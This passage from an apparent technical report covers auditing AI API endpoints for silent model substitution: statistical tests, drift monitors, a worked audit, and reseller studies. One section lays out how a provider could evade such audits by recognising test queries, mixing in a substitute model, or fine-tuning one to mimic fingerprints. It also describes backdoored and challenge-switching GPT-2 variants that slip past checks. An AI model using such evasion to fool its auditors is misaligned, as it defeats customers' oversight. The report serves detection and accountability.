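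The reasoning setting can have a larger effect, because a model that works through a question before answering may settle on a different answer. Providers of the same model set this differently. In Parikh's audit, DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned on at least 99 percent of calls at 11 of its 15 endpoints, on none at three, and on 38 percent at one. Parikh also turned reasoning off at Kimi K2.5 endpoints that had matched Kimi K2.5, and all three that gave usable answers then matched the older Kimi K2. An auditor who had profiled Kimi K2.5 only with reasoning on would have concluded that all three were serving the wrong model.

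Output token counts usually show whether a model used hidden reasoning, because they normally include it. A one-word answer that uses three output tokens leaves no room for reasoning. Product names are less reliable. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) used GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro as versions with less and more reasoning, but the input token counts for identical messages included a fixed component of about 1,425 tokens, so the two versions didn't differ in reasoning alone.

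### Drift at a single endpoint

Providers replace chips, update serving software and fix faults without changing the model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system for detecting changes in an endpoint's behaviour. Every few hours, it sends 800 requests for very short answers and converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares the new answers with a baseline using the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between the two sets minus the average distance within each set. It calculates a p-value by randomly reshuffling the answers, as in the MMD test.

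Repeating such a test makes a false alarm more likely. At a threshold of 5 percent, 20 independent tests of an unchanged endpoint would have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one. The system therefore combines the p-values into a running score based on e-values, which average at most 1 when nothing has changed. An e-value of 20 or more would occur by chance at most one time in 20. When the score passes a set limit, the system records a change and starts a new baseline.

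Leshin and colleagues tested the system by altering a model on their own server. The system needed only one measurement to detect a different model family, a newer version, new serving software, or a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit precision. It needed 18 measurements to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. As with logprob tracking, an alarm indicates when something changed but doesn't identify the change.

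Their records of commercial endpoints are a year old, but they show how much providers can differ. In November 2025, nearly every measurement of Kimi K2 on DeepInfra triggered a new alarm, while the developer's own endpoint triggered none. Alarms this frequent suggest unstable serving conditions more than repeated model changes. Providers rarely confirm an innocent cause, but when the system flagged a change at Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

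### Calls that reach several hosts

By default, a gateway can route calls for one model name to providers that differ in all these ways. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave the same DeepSeek model the same tasks through two providers. The model missed a planted detail in 61 percent of checks on Baidu and 42 percent on Novita. If a customer's calls alternated between the two, the model's abilities would seem to fluctuate.

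Routing can also contaminate the reference. Parikh built his profiles without fixing a provider, and he later estimated that 17 percent of the answers in his Mistral Small 3.2 profile came from an endpoint that didn't match the model's name. To test the effect, he built new references from other endpoints that had matched, fixing the provider for every call. Of 91 endpoints that had passed and could be rescored, 90 passed again, and the other fell narrowly to second place. An auditor can avoid the problem by naming one provider in each request and turning off the gateway's fallback to others.

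### The order of checks

With the provider fixed, an auditor can work through the remaining explanations in four steps, much as Parikh did with his mismatches:

1. **Repeat the test on another day.** This exposes temporary faults and unusual load. It also shows whether the result is specific. When Parikh repeated his test four days later, two of the four mismatched endpoints resembled different models from before, so neither of the original matches was a reliable guide to what was running.
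2. **Send a system prompt of your own.** On many servers, the caller's prompt replaces the provider's default. If the extra input tokens disappear and the endpoint now matches, the default prompt was probably the cause. If the extra tokens remain, so does the added text, and a tool-choice test may help. The reference must get the same prompt. With "You are a helpful assistant.", 21 of 22 comparison endpoints still matched their advertised model, so a short prompt should not create many new mismatches.
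3. **Compare the endpoint with other providers of the same model.** If they all differ from the reference, the reference may be out of date or may use unusual settings. If only one differs, the cause lies with that provider. This works poorly with few providers. Llama 4 Maverick had three, and the two that matched their name also failed Parikh's comparison, because each one's comparison group included the third.
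4. **Match the reasoning setting.** The auditor should set it explicitly on both sides, confirm it from the output token counts, and profile the reference with reasoning on and off.

If the output counts in the first run are far too low, the auditor can start with the last step. Cost is rarely a reason to skip a step, since Parikh's entire first round covered 104 endpoints and cost $7.20.

### When a configuration change is itself a breach

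A provider that hasn't substituted another model may still have broken its contract. If it promised 16-bit weights and serves 4-bit ones, the customer hasn't received what it paid for, even though the model is the right one. The same applies to a promised reasoning setting. Announcing the change doesn't cure the breach unless the contract allows the change. But a customer who chooses an endpoint listed as 4-bit has no grounds to complain about 4-bit weights. Many listings promise no particular precision. In Parikh's audit, 31 of the 96 endpoints didn't state one.

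If the contract doesn't address a change, the size of its effect is a better guide than the fact that it happened. Zhu and Zhang cite documentation in which Anthropic says that a model identifier fixes the weights, but that changes to the serving infrastructure can cause "minor differences in observable behavior". Differences caused by rounding or replacement chips fit that description. If turning off reasoning makes a model answer like its predecessor, the difference is not minor, and a customer could reasonably treat the result as a different product.

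Secrecy makes a change more serious when someone is relying on earlier tests. Leshin and colleagues point out that earlier safety checks may no longer apply after a silent change. A hospital that approved a model in one configuration needs to know about a new system prompt in time to retest the model, even if the provider thinks the prompt is an improvement. A provider can't give advance notice of a change caused by an equipment failure, but it can still report the change promptly.

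Hidden prompts can also cost customers money. Two DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoints that matched their advertised model billed 79 more input tokens per call than other providers did. Even if the extra text has no effect on the answers, customers are paying for input they didn't send and can't read, and they could fairly ask for an explanation or a refund.

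## Allowing for a provider that acts against the test

Added prompts and rounding can make an honest provider's endpoint fail a test. A dishonest provider's endpoint can also pass one, more easily if the provider is trying to pass.

An indifferent provider may serve the wrong model but does nothing to hide it. For example, the provider whose Llama 4 Maverick endpoint gave Gemma 4's name and token counts could easily have changed both. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a study of resellers by Zhang and colleagues, found an endpoint sold as GPT-5 whose fingerprint matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Names, token counts and response times are useful evidence against providers like these, but almost worthless against one that is trying to pass the test. These cases don't show that determined evasion is rare, because the results would not include evasion that succeeded.

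A provider that wants to pass can respond in three ways. It can try to recognise test queries and answer them with the genuine model, while sending other calls to a cheaper substitute. It can use the substitute for only some calls, so that most of the answers the auditor collects come from the genuine model. Or it can make the substitute imitate the answers that the auditor expects. Zhang and colleagues cite GhostPrint, a 2026 demonstration that fine-tuning can make a weaker model pass fingerprinting audits.

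### How the tests fared against evasion

Cai and colleagues evaluated several kinds of test against providers that try to avoid detection.

| Test | What the provider does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained to recognise a model's writing | Serves a quantized copy | The classifier fails to identify the copy |
| Questions about the model's identity | Serves another size, version or precision | The answers don't reveal the change |
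| Benchmark scores | Treats benchmark questions differently | The provider can evade the check |
| MMD equality test | Sends 20 percent of calls to a substitute | The test does no better than chance |
| Comparison of token probabilities | Makes a subtle change on a production server | Numerical noise hides the change |

They concluded that "software-only methods are fundamentally unreliable" and recommended trusted hardware instead.

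These failures have different causes, and some are easier to overcome than others. Numerical noise would be a problem even if every provider were honest. Benchmark scores fail because the questions are well known. The equality test fails because the auditor has too few answers to detect so small a difference. More answers would help, and the number needed depends on the share of calls that go to the substitute.

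### What mixing costs the auditor

Let P be the distribution of the genuine model's answers and S that of the substitute's. If a share q of calls goes to the substitute, the endpoint's distribution Q is

Q = (1 − q)P + qS

and its difference from the genuine model is

Q − P = q(S − P)

The probability of every answer therefore moves only q times as far as it would under full substitution.

In the earlier example, the genuine model answers "blue" 80 percent of the time and the substitute does so 50 percent of the time. If the substitute handles every call, the share of "blue" falls by 30 points. If it handles a tenth of the calls, the share falls by 3 points, to 77 percent. With 16 answers, the standard error of the share is 10 points, so a 30-point fall is three standard errors. For a 3-point fall to be three standard errors, the standard error has to be 1 point, which takes 1,600 answers.

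The same rule applies to the maximum mean discrepancy. The distance between the two distributions is multiplied by q. Gao and colleagues' formula gives the square of that distance, so in this example it falls from 0.18 to 0.0018. The values that chance alone produces are inversely proportional to the number of answers, so the auditor needs roughly 1/q² times as many answers. That is 25 times as many at 20 percent, 100 times at 10 percent and 10,000 times at 1 percent.

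For an audit like those of Gao and colleagues, a hundredfold increase would require about 25,000 answers and cost up to $100, which many customers could afford. But the provider could easily notice so many repeated prompts, and a test that sensitive would also detect innocent differences in precision or sampling settings, which may well be larger than the effect of a 10 percent mixture.

Mixing is cheaper to detect when the substitute sometimes gives an answer that the genuine model almost never gives. Zhang and colleagues call such an answer a tell. If a share t of the substitute's answers are tells, the chance of seeing none in m calls is (1 − qt)^m. To keep the risk of a miss below δ, the auditor needs about

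m = ln(1/δ) / (q t)

With t at one half and a 5 percent risk of a miss, the test needs 6 calls if the substitute answers everything and 60 if it answers a tenth, a tenfold increase instead of a hundredfold one. Zhang and colleagues found nearly this pattern among 17 commercial and open models, using strings of random digits. For a typical pair of models, their score ranked a mixed stream above an honest one 95 percent of the time after about 8 calls if the substitute answered 40 percent of them, 16 calls if it answered 20 percent, 32 at 10 percent and 64 at 5 percent.

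The saving depends on the genuine model almost never producing a tell. A 60-call test that fails an endpoint after a single tell will reject more than 5 percent of honest endpoints if the genuine model produces a tell more often than about once in 1,200 answers. To confirm a rate that low, the auditor would need about 3,600 reference answers without a tell. The version of IRIS that Zhang and colleagues used for simulated audits allows for some tells from honest endpoints, so the number of calls it needs still rises as 1/q². Even that allowance may not be enough on unfamiliar endpoints. When Fang and colleagues compared IRIS with their own method, IRIS wrongly flagged 4 of 16 honest endpoints.

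Fang and colleagues adapted KBF, their test of borderline facts, to detect mixing by sending each batch of up to ten questions twice. They then compared the mismatches in both rounds with those in a fresh check of the reference model. In simulations that replayed stored answers from eight pairs of models, the test detected 95 percent of mixtures once a budget substitute handled 15 to 34 percent of calls, depending on the pair. For substitutes in the same class as the claimed model, the share had to reach 22 to 55 percent. The 15 percent in the paper's abstract is therefore the best case. The simulations assigned each batch to a model at random, so they don't cover a provider that chooses according to the question.

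Both results improve on an equality test that fails when the provider substitutes on 20 percent of calls, but smaller mixtures remain hard to detect with an ordinary number of queries. A provider that substitutes on half as many calls saves about half as much, while the auditor needs two to four times as many queries. The smaller savings are some reassurance to a customer worried about overcharging, but less to a hospital, where a few substituted answers could do harm.

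After detecting a mixture, an auditor can estimate its size from the same tells:

q ≈ (f − a) / (t − a)

where f is the share of tells in the endpoint's answers and a is their share in the genuine model's. If a is 2 percent, t is 62 percent and f is 14 percent, the substitute handled about 20 percent of the test calls. If the auditor doesn't know which substitute the provider used, setting t to 100 percent gives a minimum, in this case about 12 percent. For known substitutes, Zhang and colleagues' estimates were typically within about 4 percentage points of the truth.

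Such estimates can be useful even when nobody is cheating. A gateway may openly name a fallback model for busy periods, and the estimate then indicates how often the gateway used it (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*). But the estimate covers only the auditor's own calls, so it is weak evidence of what other customers receive if the provider treats those calls differently.

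### Hiding the test in ordinary traffic

Random mixing affects test queries and ordinary calls equally, but a provider that recognises test queries can answer those with the advertised model and still substitute on ordinary calls. If it substitutes on a share q of ordinary calls and recognises a share s of the test queries, the substitute answers only a share q(1 − s) of the test queries. Suppose a provider serves the cheap model to all its customers but recognises nine test queries in ten. The auditor then sees a 10 percent mixture, and an equality test again needs a hundred times as many answers as it would without recognition.

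A provider can easily recognise many fingerprinting queries, since few customers ask for the same random digit 50 times. The rank test avoids such repetition, and Zhu and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. If the test queries come from the same distribution as ordinary traffic, a provider can't treat them better without also treating its customers' queries better.

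An audit that blends in with ordinary traffic has to use the same kinds of prompts, and the test is less powerful with some kinds than with others. The rank test's average power to detect a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B was 0.392 with chat prompts, 0.297 with mathematics problems and 0.136 with coding tasks. A software company that wants its audit to look like its usual coding requests may therefore need to send many more prompts.

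Fang and colleagues note that a provider may also choose a model according to the customer's account or the time of the request, so even ordinary questions may still stand out if they are sent all at once from a new account. An auditor can avoid this by applying the rank test to answers that a customer has already received, if the customer kept the full prompts and settings. The provider would then have had no test query to recognise, but this works only for models that the auditor can run locally.

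Ordinary-looking prompts are not a complete defence either. Zhu and colleagues have not tried their test against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider might use the genuine model only for the prompts most likely to expose the substitute.

Miao and colleagues take a different approach, which assumes that the provider may recognise some questions and tries to preserve the evidence from the rest. Their method, distributional fingerprint auditing (DFA), has five questions that each ask the model to choose from a fixed set, such as letters, numbers or colours. The auditor asks each question 50 times and compares the counts with 1,000 stored reference answers, using a chi-squared test. This gives five p-values, p₁ to p₅, which the method combines as follows:

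T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(0.5 − p_j)]

p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

A p-value near 0.5 adds almost nothing to T, while a very small one adds a lot. Suppose the provider recognises four of five questions and each of those gives a p-value of 0.5, while the fifth gives 0.0001. T is then about 637 and the combined p-value is 0.0005, so the endpoint fails. The average of the five p-values would be 0.4, and the endpoint would pass.

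Miao and colleagues tested DFA, without any evasion, on all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another, and the average p-value was below 0.005 in every case. An audit of 250 queries cost less than five cents for each of the four models they priced. But if the provider recognises all five questions, no way of combining the p-values will help detect a substitution.

The choice of questions can matter more than what the provider did to the model. *Trust from afar*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this on variants of GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. They included fine-tuned and compressed copies, one that switched its behaviour to suit the challenge, and one with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that only a trigger brings out. The switching variant evaded detection by challenges made of repeated tokens, but a single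 mixed challenge exposed it. The backdoored variant passed every ordinary set of challenges, but one query designed with the trigger in mind revealed it.

GPT-2 is far smaller than the models companies sell today, so the number of queries needed may be different for those models. The results should still depend on the questions, because a test can only detect a difference that appears in the answers to its questions. An auditor rarely knows the trigger and can't try every possibility, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ triggers of just three tokens.

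### What no test of the answers can show

Suppose a provider recognises every test query and answers all of them with the genuine model. The auditor then receives answers with the same probability distribution as an honest endpoint's, so any test based on those answers must reject both endpoints equally often. A test that rejects 5 percent of honest endpoints will reject this dishonest one 5 percent of the time, however many queries the auditor sends. Fang and colleagues say that KBF offers no cryptographic security against perfect recognition, and *Trust from afar* draws the same conclusion about statistical tests in general.

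An auditor also can't tell apart two systems that answer every possible query alike. This is a smaller problem for most customers, because a cheap model that matched an expensive one on every query would be just as useful. It would still matter to customers who paid for particular weights or whose rules exclude the substitute's developer. A provider that recognizes every audit query does more harm, because customers get worse answers while the auditor gets good ones.

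Real providers are unlikely to recognise every test. When a provider is unsure about a query, it must either risk being caught or pay to run the advertised model. It faces that choice more often when tests closely resemble ordinary calls, and a provider that never takes the risk ends up serving the advertised model. Software tests can therefore make cheating riskier and less profitable, even though, as Cai and colleagues point out, they can't guarantee which model is running.

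### Secret questions and repeatable audits

Providers can most easily recognise test questions that have been published. Radar recognition methods have to stay secret for a similar reason, and *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* concluded that the United States therefore could not share them with all its allies. Allies could still receive the resulting identifications over a shared network without getting the technology.

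An AI auditor could similarly publish its verdicts and keep its questions private. But a provider accused of substitution should be able to examine the evidence, and other researchers need the questions to reproduce a result. Miao and colleagues published all five DFA questions. This lets anyone repeat their audits, but it also lets a provider look for those questions, and five are few enough that imitating the expected answers is practical.

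Fang and colleagues publish the procedure and let each auditor generate a private set of questions, so the test relies more on changing the questions than on keeping its design secret. They also tried four other question formats, including ordinary prose reworded by GPT-4.1 mini, and KBF still detected every substitution they tested without a false alarm. A provider might still recognise the type of question, such as a request for an obscure boiling point, so auditors may need to vary the subjects as well.

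Private questions, like planted prompt-and-response pairs, stop being secret once the provider has received them. An auditor should therefore replace them regularly, especially after testing a provider it suspects.

An auditor can keep a test private during the audit and still let others check it afterwards. Before the audit, the auditor can publish a cryptographic hash of the questions, the reference answers and the pass mark, which fixes all three without revealing them. Once the auditor releases the originals after the audit, anyone can confirm that they match the hash, recalculate the result and put the same questions to the reference model.

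The suspect endpoint's provider has now seen the questions, so a pass on a repeat of the same test would prove little. A second auditor should generate new questions by the same procedure. If these also produce a mismatch, the finding no longer depends on the first auditor's choice of questions. If they don't, the provider may have changed its behaviour after the first audit, or the original result may have been a false alarm.

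## Deciding what a result proves

A mismatch that recurs with new questions is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still have an innocent cause. Before drawing a conclusion about an endpoint from a test result, an auditor needs to know how often the test is wrong and how common substitution is among similar endpoints.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose 4 percent of endpoints run a substitute model, and a test flags 95 percent of those but also wrongly flags 5 percent of honest endpoints. Out of 1,000 endpoints, 40 run a substitute, and the test flags 38 of them. It also flags 48 of the 960 honest ones. Only 38 of the 86 flags, or 44 percent, are correct.

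In general, the probability that a flagged endpoint runs a substitute is

P = π d / (π d + (1 − π) f)

where π is the share of endpoints that run a substitute, d is the detection rate and f is the false rejection rate. A pass is more reliable in this example, since only 2 of the 914 endpoints that pass run a substitute. But an auditor who passed every endpoint without testing would also be right 96 percent of the time.

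The false rejection rate matters so much because most endpoints are honest. The rank test wrongly rejected 53 percent of honest models when they had an added system prompt. At that rate, it would flag about 509 honest endpoints along with the 38 substitutes, so only 7 percent of its flags would be correct.

Published error rates may not apply to the endpoints an auditor is testing. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on three honest endpoints that they ran themselves, and it wrongly rejected them 3 percent of the time. When Fang and colleagues tested it on 16 commercial endpoints serving the right model, it rejected five. If 4 percent of endpoints served the wrong model and LLMmap detected 95 percent of those, a flag would be right 57 percent of the time at the first error rate and 11 percent at the second.

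Fang and colleagues also tested several methods on honest endpoints under various role prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents. The MMD test rejected 29 of 30, IRIS rejected six and their own KBF rejected none. With no rejections in 30 trials, KBF's actual false rejection rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent (at 95 percent confidence). At that rate, only about 30 percent of its flags would be correct, even if it caught every substitute.

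Odds make it easiest to combine evidence from several tests. At a 4 percent base rate, the odds that an endpoint runs a substitute are 1 to 24. A flag multiplies those odds by d/f, which is 19 in the first example, giving 19 to 24. A flag from a second test with the same error rates would raise them to 361 to 24, or a probability of 94 percent. Multiplying again is valid only if the two tests make their errors independently. A hidden system prompt could make two text-based tests fail together, and repeating them the next day would produce the same errors.

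### Testing many endpoints

An auditor who tests 96 honest endpoints at a threshold of 5 percent should expect about five false rejections. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0005. This keeps the chance of any false rejection below 5 percent, but it can make a test useless, because a p-value calculated from 1,000 random reshuffles can't be lower than about 0.001, so no endpoint could fail.

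The Benjamini–Hochberg correction allows some false flags and limits their expected share of all flags. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p_k ≤ 0.05 k / m

and then flags the first k endpoints. Suppose five endpoints have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.6. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the auditor flags three. The endpoint at 0.045 would have failed if tested alone. Bonferroni would flag only the endpoint at 0.001. Researchers usually report a q-value for each endpoint, which is the lowest limit on the false share at which the procedure would still flag it.

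The auditor should decide in advance which tests to group when correcting for multiple comparisons. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The researchers had planned to correct all the first-round results together but corrected each batch separately. When they retested 35 combinations of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had gained or lost a flag. Grouping the tests the same way in both rounds reduced that to six, so the grouping explains little of the instability. They did not similarly retest the official endpoints against each other, so nobody knows how many flags would have changed if the resellers had changed nothing.

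Running several tests on one endpoint also makes a false alarm more likely. *Real Money, Fake Models* recommends avoiding any unofficial reseller that fails a fingerprint check, an equality test or a check for unstable results. If each check wrongly failed 5 percent of honest endpoints, and the errors were independent, an honest endpoint would fail at least one check about 14 percent of the time. That rate may be acceptable for a researcher choosing a service, who loses little by avoiding an honest one, but it is too high for a public accusation.

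These corrections limit how often an auditor mistakes chance for a difference, but they don't account for innocent causes. Honest providers of the same model often do differ. When Zhang and colleagues used IRIS to compare pairs of OpenRouter providers serving the same model, it could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart. They attribute this to differences in precision and serving software. Miao and colleagues say their own test can't determine whether a difference comes from another model, a search tool or some other change in how the provider serves the model.

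### One audit from start to finish

On 2 October 2026, Parikh sent each of his 96 one-word questions four times to 104 OpenRouter endpoints, fixing the provider for every call. Four endpoints returned no data, and four were advertised as a model that was not on his list. That left 96 endpoints for 13 open models. The audit took 36,918 calls and cost $7.20.

For 92 endpoints, the best match among the 94 listed models was the model they claimed to serve. The comparison with other providers of the same model flagged 22 endpoints after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, including all four whose best match was not the model they claimed. With the false discovery rate limited to 5 percent, chance should account for only about one of the 22 flags, so nearly all of the differences are probably real.

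The margin is the claimed model's score minus the highest score among the other models, in nats per question. Its median was 1.6 for the 92 matches. Among the mismatches, it was −7.0 for Llama 4 Maverick, −2.4 for Mistral Small 3.2, −0.9 for Kimi K2.5 and −0.25 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Four days later Parikh repeated the test on the four mismatches, then ran it again with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The table shows the best match each time, with the claimed model's rank in brackets. The last row shows how many more input tokens were billed than other providers of the claimed model billed for the same message.

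| Claimed model | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Small 3.2 | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | Gemma 4 31B (91) | Mistral Small 2603 (5) | Kimi K2 (2) | Qwen 3.8 27B (4) |
| Four days later | Gemma 4 31B (91) | Mixtral 8x22B (3) | Kimi K2 (2) | Grok 4.5 (7) |
| With a system prompt | Gemma 4 31B (91) | Mistral Small 2603 (5) | Kimi K2 (2) | Grok 4.5 (9) |
| Extra tokens | 3 to 5 | 12 | 19, or 1 with the system prompt | 79 |

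**Llama 4 Maverick.** Every run matched the endpoint to the same model, and almost every model on the list fit the answers better than Maverick did. For three other messages, the endpoint billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens. Those counts are identical to Gemma 4 31B's through its own providers, whereas Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. Two of three answers gave the model's name as Gemma 4 and its maker as Google DeepMind. Parikh concluded that the endpoint was serving Gemma 4.

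Parikh reported this to the provider and to OpenRouter on 14 October, when the endpoint was still billing Gemma 4's token counts. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release of Maverick, but did not address the token counts, which lower precision would not change. The next day OpenRouter found Parikh's requests in its records and reproduced the counts, so a mistake on his side is unlikely. By 20 October OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint. Parikh does not say who removed it or why, so the removal adds little evidence.

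The endpoint serving Gemma 4 was one of 96, but many customers may have reached it. On the day of the audit, Parikh also made ten calls to Llama 4 Maverick without choosing a provider, and four returned that endpoint's token counts.

**Kimi K2.5.** This endpoint matched Kimi K2 and answered without reasoning, while the other providers' endpoints reasoned on every call. The provider's default prompt did not cause the match, which stayed the same when Parikh's prompt replaced the default. Other Kimi K2.5 endpoints also match Kimi K2 when reasoning is off, so the provider was probably serving Kimi K2.5 with reasoning off. However, serving Kimi K2 under the newer name would have given the same result.

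The mismatched Mistral Small 3.2 endpoint belongs to Mistral itself. Two of the three runs matched it to a later Mistral release, so the company may have been serving that release under the older name. Or it may have been serving the advertised weights with 12 tokens of added text, which Parikh's system prompt did not remove. An auditor who used Mistral's endpoint as the reference would probably have blamed the three other hosts, all of which matched Mistral Small 3.2.

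For one endpoint listed as DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best match changed from Qwen to Grok between runs, and the first result was close. The three weakest matches in the audit, with margins of 0.12 to 0.24, were other DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoints, which suggests that the method has trouble distinguishing this model from similar ones. But the claimed model ranked even lower in the later runs. The endpoint also wrote 2,100 to 3,800 tokens of reasoning about simple questions, compared with 42 to 485 at another provider that billed the same 79 extra tokens. In support of the claim, its replies named DeepSeek and its token counts fitted DeepSeek's tokenizer plus a fixed block of text. Parikh thinks the evidence suggests the endpoint was not running the claimed weights, but he leaves the case unresolved.

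Only the Maverick case was settled, because three kinds of evidence pointed to Gemma 4 and no innocent cause was likely to produce all three. A hidden system prompt could make a genuine Maverick call itself Gemma, and might change some of its one-word answers, but it would not make Maverick's tokenizer produce Gemma 4's token count on every message. In the Mistral case, the token counts and the endpoint's answer that Mistral AI made it were equally likely under both explanations, so they didn't favor either one. The same was true of the one-word answers for Kimi K2.5. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the evidence conflicted.

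Even the Maverick finding is not evidence of intent, because a provider that loaded the wrong file by accident would have returned the same answers and charged the same amount.

### Why other studies found more mismatches

Parikh found mismatches at 4 percent of endpoints and established a substitution at 1 percent. Studies of resellers report much higher rates.

| Study | What the researchers tested | Result |
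|---|---|---|
| Parikh | 96 endpoints of open models on OpenRouter | 4% did not match their name |
| Zhang and colleagues, *Real Money, Fake Models* | 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers | 46% failed LLMmap |
| Fang and colleagues | 42 endpoints on 11 reseller platforms | 29% failed KBF |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 resellers of two closed models | 45% of resellers had at least one flag |
| Lin and colleagues | Ten commercial gateways | 13% to 97% of "GPT-5" answers classified as GPT-5 |

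The samples are very different. OpenRouter names the provider behind each endpoint, and any of those providers can download the open models in Parikh's audit. *Real Money, Fake Models* excluded OpenRouter because it names its providers. It studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to leading models, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it, without documenting where they get it. The researchers searched the code published with academic papers and found 17 such services, used in 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17. The researchers tested three popular ones between September and December 2025. A seller of GPT-5 can't download the model, so it must buy access or serve something else.

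Wu and colleagues looked for resellers that a customer in the United States could pay by card or PayPal, and made sure that half charged less than the official price. They flagged seven of the ten cheap resellers and two of the ten others. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. The overall figure of 45 percent partly reflects how many cheap resellers they included. In Fang and colleagues' full sample, 10 of the 12 failures were Claude models, so a sample with fewer Claude endpoints would probably have had a lower failure rate.

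The share of endpoints that fail a test also differs from the share that run a substitute. If s is the share that fail, the share running a substitute is roughly

π = (s − f) / (d − f)

*Real Money, Fake Models* reports a 46 percent failure rate, which can include genuine models rejected by mistake. The share of models actually substituted can be estimated as the failure rate minus the false rejection rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false rejection rate. Assuming the test detects 95 percent of substitutions, the estimate is 47 percent with the study's own false rejection rate of 3 percent, but 23 percent with the 31 percent rate that Fang and colleagues measured for the same tool.

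The individual failures also suggest caution. LLMmap matched one endpoint sold as GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o, and one sold as GPT-5 mini to GPT-5. A reseller has little reason to supply a more expensive model than the customer paid for, so LLMmap probably failed to distinguish closely related models. Only four of the 11 failures were matches to another developer's model. In two of those four, LLMmap matched endpoints sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, which has only 9 billion weights. Yet these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a competition mathematics test, and the researchers say they would expect a much larger gap from GLM-4-9B. It may have been the closest entry on LLMmap's list to the model that was actually running.

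A match can be misleading too, because a provider can serve the right model with settings that make it less accurate. All three resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints passed LLMmap, but they answered only about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 percent for Google's own endpoint. The researchers suspect that the resellers had turned reasoning down or off to save money. For a customer building a medical product, that drop in accuracy could be as bad as getting a different model.

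Lin and colleagues instead classify individual answers. They classified 97 percent of one gateway's GPT-5 answers as GPT-5, the same share as for the official API, but only 13 percent of another gateway's. A low share could come from a different model, a mixture of models or changed settings. They do not name the gateways, so nobody else can retest them.

Test errors alone don't easily explain such large differences between these studies, and unofficial resellers of closed models probably substitute more often than OpenRouter's providers of open models. How much an auditor should trust a flag depends on how common substitution is. If a test catches 95 percent of substitutes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine endpoints, a flag is right 16 percent of the time when 1 percent of endpoints run a substitute, and 86 percent of the time when a quarter do.

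### Wording the verdict

The labels in these studies can sound stronger than the evidence behind them. Wu and colleagues call a difference "confirmed" if its q-value is below 0.05 and the reseller's accuracy differs from the official endpoint's by more than 20 percentage points. They explain that such a difference doesn't confirm a substitution or a lasting problem, but a customer who sees only the label could easily think it does. *Real Money, Fake Models* uses "deceptive model claim" for any endpoint whose fingerprint matches a model other than the one it is sold as. The researchers say the term doesn't establish intent, although "deceptive" normally implies it.

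Wording that describes the observation is safer. Four verdicts cover most cases:

| Verdict | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the claim | The claimed model ranks first by a normal margin, or the endpoint passes an equality test with known power | Small mixtures, changed settings, and a provider that recognises the test |
| Different from peers | A difference from other providers that survives correction for multiple tests and recurs on another day | Whether the model or its configuration differs |
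| Inconsistent with the claim | Repeated failure against a checked reference under matched settings, with no likely innocent cause | Which model is running |
| Identified as another model | The same match in every run, plus evidence that a system prompt could not produce, such as another model's token counts | Why it happened, and whether the provider knew |

A report that a result is "consistent with the claim" should also state what the test could have missed. Wu and colleagues simulated a reseller that answered some of its GPT-6 Astra calls with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Their test flagged the reseller 78 percent of the time when Luna answered half of the calls, but only 4 percent of the time when Luna answered a quarter. Passing the test is therefore poor evidence that a reseller isn't using Luna for a quarter of its calls.

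In Parikh's audit, 18 endpoints were consistent with the claim but different from their peers, and another 74 matched their name and were not flagged. The Kimi K2.5 endpoint was different from its peers, probably because its reasoning was turned off. The DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoint was inconsistent with the claim. Mistral's was too, though less clearly, because nobody outside the company can read its 12 added tokens. Added text seldom changed the match at other endpoints. Only the Llama 4 Maverick endpoint meets the standard for being identified as another model.

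The verdict should also give the dates of the tests, the number of endpoints tested and the reference used. For the Maverick endpoint, it could read: "On 2 and 6 October 2026, this endpoint's answers matched Gemma 4 31B, not Llama 4 Maverick. On 14 October it was still billing Gemma 4's token counts. We do not know why." The dates matter because endpoints change. Wu and colleagues flagged nine resellers in their first round, and only six of them still had a flag in the second.

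## Obtaining proof from the provider, and what audits should require

More queries would not have settled the Kimi K2.5 case, because the answers would have been the same under either explanation. Queries also cannot expose a provider that recognises every test. In both situations, the auditor needs evidence that only the provider can supply. Identification then depends on the provider's cooperation again, but some of this evidence is much harder to fake than a model name.

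### How attestation works

Attestation depends on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everyone else, including the machine's operator. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a current arrangement for AI. An Intel processor runs the serving software in memory that it encrypts with keys the operator never holds. An Nvidia GPU extends the same protection to the weights and the text it is processing. An auditor could use this to identify a model as follows:

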